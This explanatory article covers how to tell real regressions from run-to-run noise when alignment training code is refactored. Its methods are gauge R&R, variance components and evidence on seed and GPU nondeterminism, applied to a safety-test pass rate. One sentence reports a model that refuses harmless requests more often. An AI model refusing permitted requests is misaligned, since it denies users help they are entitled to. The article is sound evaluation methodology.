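# Telling real regressions from noise when reproducing alignment training recipes

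## What can a lower score after a code change mean?

An alignment training recipe is the data, code, settings and order of stages that turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Teams that maintain a recipe keep changing its code to tidy it, speed it up or move to newer libraries. A change like this that should not affect the results is called a refactor. To check a refactor, a team trains a model again from the same recipe and compares the new scores with the old ones, which almost never match exactly. A lower score may be a regression, meaning a lasting fall in the expected score caused by the code change, or it may be variation that comes from training and measuring a model twice, even with the same code.

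Suppose a team refactors its training code without intending to change the results. According to the team's records from some months ago, the model trained with the old code passed 86% of a safety test with 500 prompts. The team trains one model with the new code on the same data, and it passes 83%. That is 15 fewer passes, and it raises the number of failures by about a fifth, from 70 to 85. The team now has to decide whether to adopt the new code.

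### What the recipe trains and what the test measures

Modern recipes typically combine three kinds of training, as *WildTrace* (2026) sets out. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers to prompts. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shifts the model's probabilities towards the better answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may be a fixed rule, such as a check of a maths result, or a second model's estimate of what people would prefer.

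The stages run in series, each starting from the checkpoint (the saved weights) of the previous stage. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon with eight such stages, and notes that their order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters. The paper also counts infrastructure as part of the recipe, including consistent handling of the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. This makes refactoring difficult, because code that looks incidental to training is part of what made the model good.

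Any training stage can change a model's safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey et al., 2026) tested the published 7B checkpoints of Olmo 3, a fully open model family, on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the branch for ordinary chat, SFT lowered that rate to 3.0%, DPO raised it again, and the final RL checkpoint was at 3.9%. A bug in one stage can therefore undo safety gains from an earlier one.

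The most obvious measure is how often the model refuses harmful requests. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so laboratories also measure how often it refuses harmless requests. A model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity test cases for its coding tool, but also refused harmless requests more often. Laboratories usually measure general helpfulness with a preference win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's. The last stage of the Rufus-Air recipe raised its win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%.

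The judge is nearly always another AI model. For a safety test it reads the request and the answer, and decides whether the answer gives real help with something harmful. Latif and colleagues write the resulting unsafe rate as a double average:

U = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ h(xᵢ, yᵢₖ)

Here xᵢ is one of n prompts, or items, yᵢₖ is the k-th of K answers that the model samples for it, and h is the judge's verdict, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The pass rate is 1 − U. In the running case, n is 500, K is 1, and the sum of the verdicts rose from 70 to 85. Latif and colleagues stress that the rate depends on the judge, the prompts, the inference mode and the decoding settings as well as on the model. When they score final answers, they don't count a missing answer as a refusal, and a team whose script does will get a different number from the same model.

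### Train, generate, grade

A score comes from three steps: training a checkpoint, generating answers with it, and grading those answers. Each step can introduce randomness, and a team can repeat any step while keeping the earlier ones fixed.

Repeating only the grading takes little compute. The team sends the saved answers to the judge again, so any change in the score must come from the judge. To repeat the generation, the team has the same checkpoint answer the 500 prompts again. Models usually pick each word partly at random, to a degree set by a number called temperature, so the answers differ and some verdicts differ with them. Repeating the training means running the whole recipe again with a new training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data.

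Teams skip that last repeat because it takes so much time and compute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about nine days of SFT, DPO and RL for its 32B reasoning model on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. The nine days include learning-rate searches that a straight retraining could leave out, but the final RL run alone took about five days, including at least one spent on stability problems.

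The published study closest to the running case did repeat its runs, though on much smaller models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) gave fine-tuned models 440 unsafe prompts and had a judge model label each answer. They first tested one fixed model five times at temperature 0.7, to isolate the variation that comes from generation. Then they fine-tuned five times on the same data with different seeds and tested the results at temperature 0, so that the differences came from training and not sampling. At temperature 0.7, both training and sampling add variation, and one setup gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

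People mix these repeats up when they use error bars. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models with corrected versions of their own wrong answers, distinguishes "training seeds" from "evaluation seeds" because their effects differed about fiftyfold in its experiments. A narrow error bar over evaluation seeds means that the same checkpoint would get the same score again, but it doesn't show what a second training run would score. Manufacturing engineers have a standard method, gauge R&R, for measuring how much of the total variation comes from each source.

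### Three verdicts and two ways to get them wrong

The first possible explanation for the 83% is that the training got worse. Perhaps the new data loader cuts off the end of long conversations, or a rewritten loss function weights short answers differently. In that case, the new code will keep producing weaker models on average, and retraining will not help until somebody fixes the fault.

The measurement may also have changed. The evaluation stack is everything that turns a checkpoint into a score: prompts, chat template, the software and hardware that run the model, decoding settings, and judge. If any of it differs from what produced the 86%, the two scores aren't directly comparable. The effect can be large. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. The grader had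 been marking "96.12" wrong when the answer key had "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the fixes, and with a less restrictive program around the model, the score was 95%.

Smaller shifts are harder to spot. Latif and colleagues took Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without visible reasoning, and changed only that setting, keeping the weights identical. The unsafe rate rose by 1.7 to 9.1 points, depending on model size. A library upgrade that silently changed such a default could produce the team's three-point drop without any change in training. Sometimes the change is deliberate. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the judge in AlpacaEval, a popular preference test, with a newer model for reliability and to cut the cost by about 90%. The replacement was sensible, but a win rate from the old judge can't serve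 as a baseline for one from the new judge. The months-old 86% in the running case is suspect for this reason.

The third verdict is that nothing changed but chance. The old code, run again, might well have given 83% too.

A lower score can have more than one cause. In a three-point drop, a stricter judge might account for two points and a training bug for the third. Worse, a more lenient judge could hide a real drop, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the refactor was harmless.

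A team raises a false alarm when it blames a code change for a lower score that the change didn't cause. This wastes engineers' time and delays a change the team wanted. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe a similar loss of time in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. Their models, fine-tuned to reason in Greek, did not beat the base model on accuracy. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets to fix the problem. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and the score moved by more than any effect they had been interpreting.

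The opposite error is a missed regression, where the team attributes a real drop to noise. Users then get a model that fails more often. The loss also tends to persist, because the team will use the 83% as the baseline for the next refactor, and a few more missed drops of three points each add up to a loss nobody would have approved all at once. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A team that investigates every dip will rarely miss a regression but will spend much of its time investigating noise, while a team that waits for overwhelming evidence will waste less time but miss more regressions.

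### Is the checkpoint worse, or is the code?

A lower score after a code change can mean that one particular checkpoint is worse than another, or that the new code produces worse checkpoints on average. The first matters to a team choosing which model to release, and the second to a team deciding whether to adopt a refactor. Teams deciding on a refactor very often compare two particular checkpoints and believe they have learned whether the new code is worse on average.

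The 500 items used to test the checkpoints are a sample of all the requests the team might have tested, and another 500 would have given somewhat different scores. The standard deviation is the typical distance of single values from their mean. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and 86% of items pass, it is √(0.86 × 0.14), or about 0.35. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score itself across imagined repeats of the test. Dividing 0.35 by √500 gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for the old checkpoint. The new checkpoint's standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.3 points if the results are treated as independent.

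A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeats. It extends roughly two standard errors each way, so here the true change lies somewhere between a fall of 7.5 points and a gain of 1.5. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the checkpoints were really equally good. It is about 0.19, well above the customary threshold of 0.05, so the usual verdict would be "not significant". That is weak comfort. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists, and for a true drop of three points this one has a power of about one in four. It would miss three such regressions out of four. (Both checkpoints answered the same prompts, and a test that uses this pairing can do better.)

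Suppose the new checkpoint had scored 80%. The same arithmetic gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the team can be fairly confident that the new checkpoint is weaker, but it still does not know whether the refactor caused the drop. To find out, it has to compare training runs, and it has only one from the old code and one from the new. With one run of each, it cannot estimate how much scores vary between runs, however many prompts it adds. If the team had trained the old code five times and got 83, 84, 85, 86 and 87%, the standard deviation between runs would be about 1.6 points, and the 83% from the new code would look ordinary.

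Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, trained 100,000 networks for each of seven text-labelling tasks, using the same code and configuration and changing only the random numbers. They split the networks at random into two groups and compared pairs across the groups as if two rival methods had produced them. A sound way of comparing methods would find a significant difference, at the 0.05 threshold, in at most 5% of pairs. They found one in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. Choosing the best of 50 networks on separate data before each comparison reduced the false alarms only slightly, to between 9% and 29%. The test was working correctly, because the paired networks really did differ, but it was a mistake to read a difference between two models as a difference between two methods. The same reasoning applies to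 language models, though the percentages may not, since these networks were small by present standards.

A single run can also make a recipe look better than it is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains language models with random rewards, and one of its comparisons on OLMo-2 used 32 seeds per arm. The first arm's average gain was, if anything, lower than the second's, but four of its runs gained more than ten points and none of the second arm's did. Comparing any one of those four with a single run from the second arm would have wrongly suggested that the first arm was better.

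A single run can still be informative. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports an AI tutor whose behaviour collapsed after fine-tuning, with only one training run per condition and so no estimate of run-to-run variation. But the collapse affected every case, at every adapter size, and happened again on 200 fresh cases, so luck is a poor explanation. If the refactored code had cut the pass rate from 86% to 10%, the team could start looking for the bug without a statistical test, but it can't do that for a three-point drop.

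*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that varying only the seed gives a small and biased sample of what a method can do, since other settings would produce other models. This is a serious objection to using seeds as the yardstick when comparing two architectures, because each should be run with settings that suit it. It matters much less for a refactor, which is supposed to give the old results with the old settings. If the new code could match the 86% only with a different learning rate, the refactor would have failed, and the team would want to know.

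## How does gauge R&R split the variation in a score?

Gauge R&R is short for gauge repeatability and reproducibility (American sources write "gage"). Factories run this study before relying on a measuring instrument, because an inconsistent instrument leads inspectors to scrap good parts and ship bad ones. Several workers, called operators, each measure the same set of parts several times. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), a guide from a statistical software maker, advises picking the operators at random, and the parts at random from the full range the process produces.

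Because every operator measures the same parts, the sources of variation can be separated. Repeatability is the spread in readings when one operator measures the same part more than once. Gauge reproducibility is the spread between different operators' averages for the same parts, and it is unrelated to reproducing a recipe. The remaining variation is the real difference between parts, which is what the factory wanted to measure.

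Statistics By Jim's *What is Gage R&R?* describes a study in which three operators measured the thickness of ten parts three times each. Differences between parts made up 89.3% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the instrument 3.1% (repeatability) and the operators 7.6% (gauge reproducibility). The operators added more than twice as much variance as the instrument, so the factory should reduce the differences between operators before it buys a better gauge.

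A team with an unexplained drop in a safety score wants that kind of diagnosis. The team can apply gauge R&R by treating a checkpoint as the part, a judge as the operator, and a second evaluation as the second reading.

### The model

The usual analysis writes each score as a sum. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, give the factory version. With checkpoints for parts and judges for operators, it becomes:

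Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + Cᵢ + Jⱼ + (CJ)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Yᵢⱼₖ is the pass rate that checkpoint i gets from judge j on the k-th repeat, and μ is the overall mean. Cᵢ is how far checkpoint i scores above or below average, and Jⱼ is the leniency of judge j. The interaction (CJ)ᵢⱼ is how much more lenient or harsh judge j is than usual when scoring checkpoint i. For example, one checkpoint might pad its refusals with general background, and one judge might count that as help. The error εᵢⱼₖ is the remaining variation.

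The model treats each of these terms as an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the variance of each distribution is called a variance component. Variances of independent terms add up, unlike standard deviations, so the calculations are in squared percentage points. Educational researchers have long used the same kind of model for test scores, under the name generalizability theory, and several recent studies of AI scores borrow it from that field.

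When the checkpoint generates new answers for each repeat, the error includes both the randomness of generation and the judge's inconsistency. If the judge rescores saved answers instead, the error includes only the judge's inconsistency, and gauge R&R attributes the randomness of that one generation to the checkpoint.

Each repeat also has to be a new measurement. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 350,000 verdicts from language-model judges and found at first that 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte identical, because the service relaying the calls had stored the first response and was returning it again. The error component came out as zero, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

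### From mean squares to components

Suppose the team trains the old code five times with different seeds. Three judges each grade every checkpoint twice on the same 500 prompts, with new answers each time, which gives 30 scores. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The standard method, analysis of variance (ANOVA), reduces the 30 scores to four mean squares. The checkpoint mean square is the variance of the five checkpoint averages multiplied by the number of scores in each average. Each checkpoint has six scores (three judges times two repeats), so if the five averages have a variance of 4.33, the mean square is 6 × 4.33, or about 26. Each judge has ten scores, so a variance of 2.2 among the three judge averages gives a judge mean square of 22. The interaction mean square comes from the 15 checkpoint-and-judge averages, after subtracting the overall effects of checkpoint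 and judge, and is 2 here. The error mean square is the average variance within the 15 pairs of repeats, which is 1 here.

The 4.33 includes more than the variance between checkpoints. Even five equally good checkpoints would get slightly different averages, because interaction and error don't cancel out completely over six scores. The interaction mean square determines how much to subtract.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value of the mean square | Component |
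|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 4 | 26 | σ²(ε) + 2σ²(CJ) + 6σ²(C) | (26 − 2) / 6 = 4 |
| Judge | 2 | 22 | σ²(ε) + 2σ²(CJ) + 10σ²(J) | (22 − 2) / 10 = 2 |
| Checkpoint × judge | 8 | 2 | σ²(ε) + 2σ²(CJ) | (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Error | 15 | 1 | σ²(ε) | 1 |

The degrees of freedom count the independent pieces of information used to calculate each mean square. Five averages have four degrees of freedom, since the fifth can be calculated from the other four and the overall mean.

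For a checkpoints, b judges and n repeats, OriginLab's *Algorithm for Gage R&R Study* gives the general formulas:

- error: σ²(ε) = MS(ε)
- interaction: σ²(CJ) = (MS(CJ) − MS(ε)) / n
- judge: σ²(J) = (MS(J) − MS(CJ)) / (an)
- checkpoint: σ²(C) = (MS(C) − MS(CJ)) / (bn)

A statistics package may give slightly different numbers for these data. OriginLab's procedure first tests the interaction and drops it from the model if it isn't significant. Here the ratio of the interaction mean square to the error mean square is 2/1, which gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the program would combine the interaction with the error. The error component then becomes 1.35, the judge component 2.07 and the checkpoint component 4.11. These changes are small, but it is safer to keep an interaction that a small study had little chance of detecting.

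As standard deviations, the original components are 2 points between checkpoints, 1.4 between judges, 0.7 for the interaction and 1 for the error.

### The factory's verdict on this evaluation

All the components except the checkpoint component count as measurement variance. They add up to 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 out of a total of 7.5, or 47% of the variance. Factories usually quote the share in standard deviations, which is √(3.5/7.5), or 68%. Both percentages describe the same data, so a report that gives one without its unit is easy to misread. Shares in standard deviations also don't sum to 100%, since the checkpoints' share is 73%.

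Another common summary is the number of distinct categories, or how many groups of parts the instrument can tell apart. Minitab's *What is the number of distinct categories?* defines it as 1.41 times the standard deviation of the parts divided by the standard deviation of the measurement, rounded down. In the example, this is 1.41 × 2/1.87 = 1.5, which rounds down to 1.

Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* lists the usual thresholds, which come from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) manual on measurement systems (fourth edition, 2010). A measurement system is acceptable if its standard deviation is below 10% of the total and unacceptable if it is above 30%. Between those limits, acceptability depends on the application and the costs. Squaring the limits gives 1% and 9% of the variance. The manual also sets a minimum of five distinct categories. According to Minitab's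 *Understanding "Number of Distinct Categories" in Your Gage R&R Output* (2011), AIAG regards a system with fewer than two as worthless for controlling a process, because it can't tell one part from another. The example misses all of these thresholds by a wide margin.

The statistician Donald Wheeler uses a less strict scheme, which sorts instruments into four classes by the share of variance that comes from the parts. Here that share is 4/7.5, or 53%, which puts the evaluation in the second class. An instrument in this class has at least an 88% chance of detecting a shift of three standard deviations in the process average within ten subgroups of measurements. Minitab attributes the disagreement to different purposes: AIAG's limits come from an industry with tight tolerances, and Wheeler's from efforts to detect shifts in an average. A refactor may shift an average, so Wheeler's purpose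 is closer to the team's. But ten subgroups require ten rounds of sampling from the process, and the team in the running case has only one new checkpoint.

### Why the acceptance ratio misleads here

In a factory, part-to-part variation is signal, because bolts really do differ in thickness and a good gauge shows it. The five checkpoints in the example also differ, but only because of their seeds, so checkpoint-to-checkpoint variation is noise when the question is about the code, such as whether to accept a refactor. This is usually the noise that takes the most compute to reduce.

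The acceptance ratio can therefore improve as comparisons between recipes become less informative. If training became so unstable that the checkpoint component rose from 4 to 100 while the judges stayed the same, the measurement share would fall from 68% to 18% and the number of categories would rise to 7. By AIAG's rules, the evaluation would have improved from unacceptable to passable. But two runs of identical code would typically differ by 14 points, so the team could learn almost nothing from comparing two runs. If instead the recipe were so stable that every seed gave an equally good checkpoint, the measurement share would be 100%, the worst possible value, even though a single run per arm would be more informative than with any less stable recipe.

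The ratio depends as much on which objects are measured as on the instrument. In Anand's study, differences between models accounted for 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in scores on two well-known benchmarks when the panel included models from 2024 through the newest. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, that share was between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets of prompts. Five checkpoints from one recipe are about as alike as models can get, so a low share is little evidence of whether the evaluation is any good. Jiang and Yang warn more generally that a threshold set for one of these ratios doesn't carry over to another decision without further assumptions about spread, tolerance and losses. The team should use the variance components instead of the ratio.

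### A design that includes the code

The five checkpoints so far all came from the old code. To study the refactor, the team has to add code version to the statistical model as a factor, with a different role from the judge's.

Two factors are *crossed* when every level of one is combined with every level of the other, as when every judge grades every checkpoint. A factor is *nested* in another when each of its levels belongs to only one level of the other. Checkpoints are nested in code version because each checkpoint comes from only one version. Using the same seed numbers for both versions doesn't by itself change this. If the refactor changes the order in which the program draws random numbers, a run with seed 7 in the old code is no more closely matched to seed 7 in the new code than to any other seed.

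Judges remain crossed with everything, and so do the machines that run the evaluation. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Expanded Gage R&R Study* adds such a third factor to the factory model in the same way as the operator, with all its interactions. Put together, the model for the team's question is:

Y = μ + V(version) + C(checkpoint within version) + J(judge) + M(machine) + interactions + ε

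V is the effect of the code version. If V is lower for the new code than for the old, the new code has a regression equal to the difference. C is the run-to-run variation. Among the interactions, version × judge matters because it can make the size of a regression depend on the judge. For example, a refactor that makes refusals terser may lower the score by five points with one judge and not change it with another.

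ANOVA tests whether V differs between versions by comparing the gap between the two arms with the spread of checkpoints within each arm. That spread has 2 × (r − 1) degrees of freedom when each arm has r training runs. With one run per arm, it has none, no matter how many judges and machines the team adds.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applied a nested design to sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding interpretable features in a model's internal activity. The study trained four variants with three seeds each and scored every run at nine points late in training, giving 108 scores per metric. On two standard metrics, differences between variants accounted for only 9% and 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from differences between seeds and between points in the same run, so a ranking based on one run of each variant would have mostly reflected noise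 on those metrics.

The 500 prompts don't have a term of their own, and *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) illustrates why. The study compared two kinds of small game-playing agent, with 30 training seeds per kind, 64 test maps and three re-evaluations of every agent. For the simpler kind, the map component of the variance in a single game was 0.0911, almost thirty times the seed component of 0.0032. But both kinds played the same 64 maps, so the maps' difficulty cancelled in the comparison. After averaging over the maps, seeds contributed 0.0032 to the variance of an agent's score, the randomness of one evaluation 0.0021, and the tendency of particular seeds to do well on particular maps 0.0003. Seeds were the smallest component in a single game, but they contributed more than half of the variance that affected the comparison.

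In a safety test, prompts correspond to maps. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) points out that in test sets generally, all runs usually face the same items, so seeds and items are crossed. The average difficulty of the prompts therefore cancels out when arms are compared. A checkpoint may still happen to do better or worse on those particular prompts than it would on others, and the worked example includes that variation in the checkpoint component.

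### Back to the three-point drop

The components can now be put to work on the 86% and the 83%. Suppose that one judge grades both checkpoints on the same machine. The judge's leniency then affects both scores equally and cancels. The difference between the scores still contains two checkpoint effects, two interactions and two errors, and its variance is

2 × (4 + 0.5 + 1) = 11,

which gives a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If each arm had a different judge, drawn at random from judges like these, leniency would no longer cancel. The variance would be 2 × (4 + 2 + 0.5 + 1) = 15, and the standard deviation 3.9 points.

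Given these figures, a three-point drop is unremarkable. Two runs of identical code would score at least three points apart about 37% of the time with a shared judge, and about 44% of the time with different judges.

The same components lead to a quite different conclusion when the team compares only these two checkpoints, with this judge and these prompts. Run-to-run variation no longer counts as noise, which leaves only the two errors, with a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The earlier figure of 2.3 points was larger because it also allowed for the luck of drawing those 500 prompts. The drop is now about 2.1 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.03. The team could reasonably conclude that its new model does worse on this test, but it would have no good reason to blame the refactor.

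The components also show where effort would be wasted. If the team evaluated each checkpoint ten times and averaged the results, the error component would fall from 1 to 0.1, but the standard deviation for the code question would fall only from 3.3 to 3.0 points. Adding prompts wouldn't remove the interaction between checkpoint and judge. Anand shows that this kind of term shrinks only with more judges. The 4 in the formula comes from training, and only more training runs can reduce its contribution. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot across the factors that vary in practice and using the components to plan a larger study.

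### Few levels make poor estimates

The discussion so far treats the variance components as known, but they were estimated from five checkpoints and three judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, shows how imprecise such estimates can be. In its simulated data, three language models rate 120 pieces of writing, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Even with 7,200 ratings, the component for differences in severity between the models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The component for wording was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The interval for the run-to-run component was much narrower, from 0.104 to 0.112, because thousands of ratings provide information about variation between repeats. The variance between models is estimated from only three averages, however many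 ratings go into each.

The approximation Kishore uses gives similar results for the worked example. The judge component of 2 has an interval from about 0.5 to about 155 squared points, so three judges are too few to estimate it precisely. The checkpoint component of 4 has an interval from about 1.3 to 44, which means the standard deviation of run-to-run variation could be anywhere from 1.2 to 6.6 points. The error component has a narrower interval, from 0.55 to 2.4, using Jiang and Yang's exact formula for repeatability.

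That uncertainty carries over to the 3.3 points. The standard deviation of a difference between two runs is about 2.4 points at the low end of the interval for checkpoints and about 9.5 at the high end. A three-point drop is below the usual threshold anywhere in that range, so the conclusion holds here. For a six-point drop, the conclusion would depend on the true standard deviation, because six points is 2.5 standard deviations at the low end and 0.6 at the high end.

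The estimated standard deviation between parts becomes more accurate only slowly as a study adds parts. Minitab's *Gage R&R Study (Crossed)* simulated 5,000 studies for each design and compared this estimate with the true value. With three parts, the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 0.15 to 1.94 times the true value. The range was 0.34 to 1.67 with five parts and 0.55 to 1.44 with ten, the number that industrial guidelines recommend. To get within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence, a study needs about 35 parts. A factory can supply that many, but training 35 checkpoints at Olmo 3's pace of about nine days per run would occupy the cluster for about ten months.

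For small studies, Minitab suggests using an estimate of the variation from a large body of past data. Alignment teams rarely have such an estimate, but they could build one over time. Each retraining of an unchanged recipe adds a degree of freedom if the team keeps the checkpoint and can grade it again with the current judge.

### Negative estimates and yes-or-no scores

Because the formulas subtract one mean square from another, an estimated component can be negative. If the interaction mean square in the example had been 0.8 instead of 2, the interaction component would have been (0.8 − 1)/2 = −0.1. A true variance can't be negative, so this means the true value is small and sampling error pushed the estimate below zero. OriginLab's software reports zero in such cases. Jiang and Yang point out that replacing the value changes the statistical procedure, and that honest reporting requires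 disclosing it. A zero in a table of components is better read as "too small for this study to detect" than as "absent". A team that reads a zero for run-to-run variation as "absent" will wrongly conclude that one run per arm is enough.

Pass/fail data cause a different problem. The model assumes the same error variance for every checkpoint, but the noise in a pass rate depends on the rate. Over 500 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points at 86% but 0.6 points at 98%. This difference hardly matters for scores as close as 86% and 83%, but when one checkpoint is near the ceiling and another is far below it, the variance components average over unlike cases. Each verdict is also 0 or 1, so the verdicts aren't normally distributed. The formulas for the components don't need normality, but the F-tests and the exact interval for repeatability do. Reveron-Fonseca, whose outcomes were also successes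 and failures, got intervals by resampling the training seeds instead. Kishore recommends checking short scales with many scores at the top or bottom against a model built for ordered categories.

Evaluation noise is a bigger problem when a team turns a whole score into a yes-or-no verdict. Reveron-Fonseca also classified each run as having learned the task if its success rate passed a threshold at two checks in a row. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between seeds in the stronger type of agent's final success rate, but 76% of the variance in the verdict. Re-evaluating the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. A release rule such as "at least 85% on the safety test" has the same weakness, because a checkpoint whose long-run average is exactly 85% will pass on about half of its attempts.

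### A judge chosen on purpose

The model treats judges as random draws, but few teams pick a judge that way. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) gives the usual distinction between *fixed* factors, for which a study can observe all the levels that matter, and *random* factors, for which the observed levels are a sample from a larger population. Code version is fixed because the team cares about only two versions, while training seeds are random because no particular seed matters to the team. Judges can be either, depending on the claim the team wants to make.

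Kishore found that the reliability of a score averaged over all models and wordings was 0.93 when three models were treated as a random sample of possible raters. Treating the same models as fixed raised it to 0.98, because their disagreements about particular pieces of writing then counted as part of what the panel measures. Kishore accepts the higher figure only for claims about how this panel rates, not for claims about any capable model. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) treats its five judges as fixed. Each judge has a constant offset from the panel's average, and the offsets sum to zero, so judges add variance only when a study uses just part of the panel.

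In the running case, the figure of 3.9 points is therefore less useful than it looks, because it describes two judges drawn at random. If the team replaced one specific judge with another between the 86% and the 83%, the gap in leniency between those two is a constant, which the team can measure by having both judges grade the same saved answers. Treating that gap as random noise would widen the error bar around a number the team could correct. The reverse mistake is to find a drop with one fixed judge and conclude that the model has become less safe in general, when the result holds only for safety as that judge scores it.

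Choosing between fixed and random effects doesn't help with an error that all the judges share. Kishore built one into the simulated ratings by making the models favor longer answers more than human raters did. The variance components didn't reveal this bias. It inflated the component for real differences between answers, because longer answers consistently scored better, and the ratings agreed with the human ones by every conventional standard. The bias showed only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each answer. A refactor that changed the typical length of a model's answers could move a score in the same way, with every judge in agreement.

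## How much do scores change when the same recipe is trained again?

The worked example assumed a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, an invented figure. Studies that trained one recipe several times report standard deviations from about half a point to more than four points on safety and reasoning scores. Sometimes one run scores far below the others only because of its random seed.

### What a training seed controls

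The seed nearly always sets the order of the examples. SFT and DPO update the weights after each small batch, so a new order changes the sequence of updates. Many teams train adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model, because this takes much less memory than training every weight. In LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, half of these matrices start at random values set by the seed. In recipes that use dropout, the seed also determines which of the network's units are randomly switched off at each step.

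Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness, because the model writes its own training data. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method, has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, give the weight of answer i as

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where Rᵢ is the reward for that answer, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If every answer earns the same reward, each Rᵢ equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the prompt on that pass. Suppose the reward is simply pass or fail, and the model solves a certain prompt 10% of the time. In a group of five, the size that Ma and colleagues use, all five answers fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The seed therefore has a lot of influence over when the model first learns from that prompt.

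Small early differences can grow, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind. A basic training step is θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss that training tries to reduce and η for the learning rate. If two runs process the same batch from weights that differ by a small amount δ, the difference after the step is about

(I − ηH)δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In directions where the loss curves gently upwards, the difference shrinks. Where the loss curves downwards, it grows. A gap that grew by only 1% per step would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps. Real runs don't keep the same curvature for that long, but a difference in the seventh decimal place can still matter by the end.

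### The same seed can give a different model

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same checkpoint. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Training adds up gradients over many examples and often over many GPUs. The order of those sums can change with the number of GPUs, how the software splits the work between them (parallelism), and the kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic. Refactors often change the code for parallelism and kernels. Even on the same machine, some kernels add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, although there are slower kernels that keep the order fixed.

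Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the effect in pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model twice more with the same seed, code and data, and bit-identical starting weights. They then gave all their base models the same safety training, sampled 20 answers from each resulting model to each of 3,212 adversarially worded harmful requests, and recorded how often it refused each request. They compared pairs of models by correlating their refusal rates across requests, correcting for sampling noise.

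Models built on the same pretraining run correlated at 0.985. The correlation was 0.814 when the models came from pretraining runs with different seeds, and only slightly higher, at 0.844, when those runs shared a seed.

The two new runs used the same machines and software, but their models correlated at only 0.851. The first new model correlated at 0.839 with the original, which another group had pretrained on its own machines, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations includes zero. Ordinary GPU nondeterminism was therefore enough to make the runs diverge, and moving to new hardware added no detectable difference. The experiment changed hardware and software together, so it can't separate the effects of GPU count, parallelism and kernels. Pretraining on 100 billion tokens also takes far more steps than SFT or DPO, which gives differences longer to grow,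 so alignment runs that share a seed may stay closer together. Even so, a team can't assume that using the same seed for the old and new code removes run-to-run variation from the comparison.

### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

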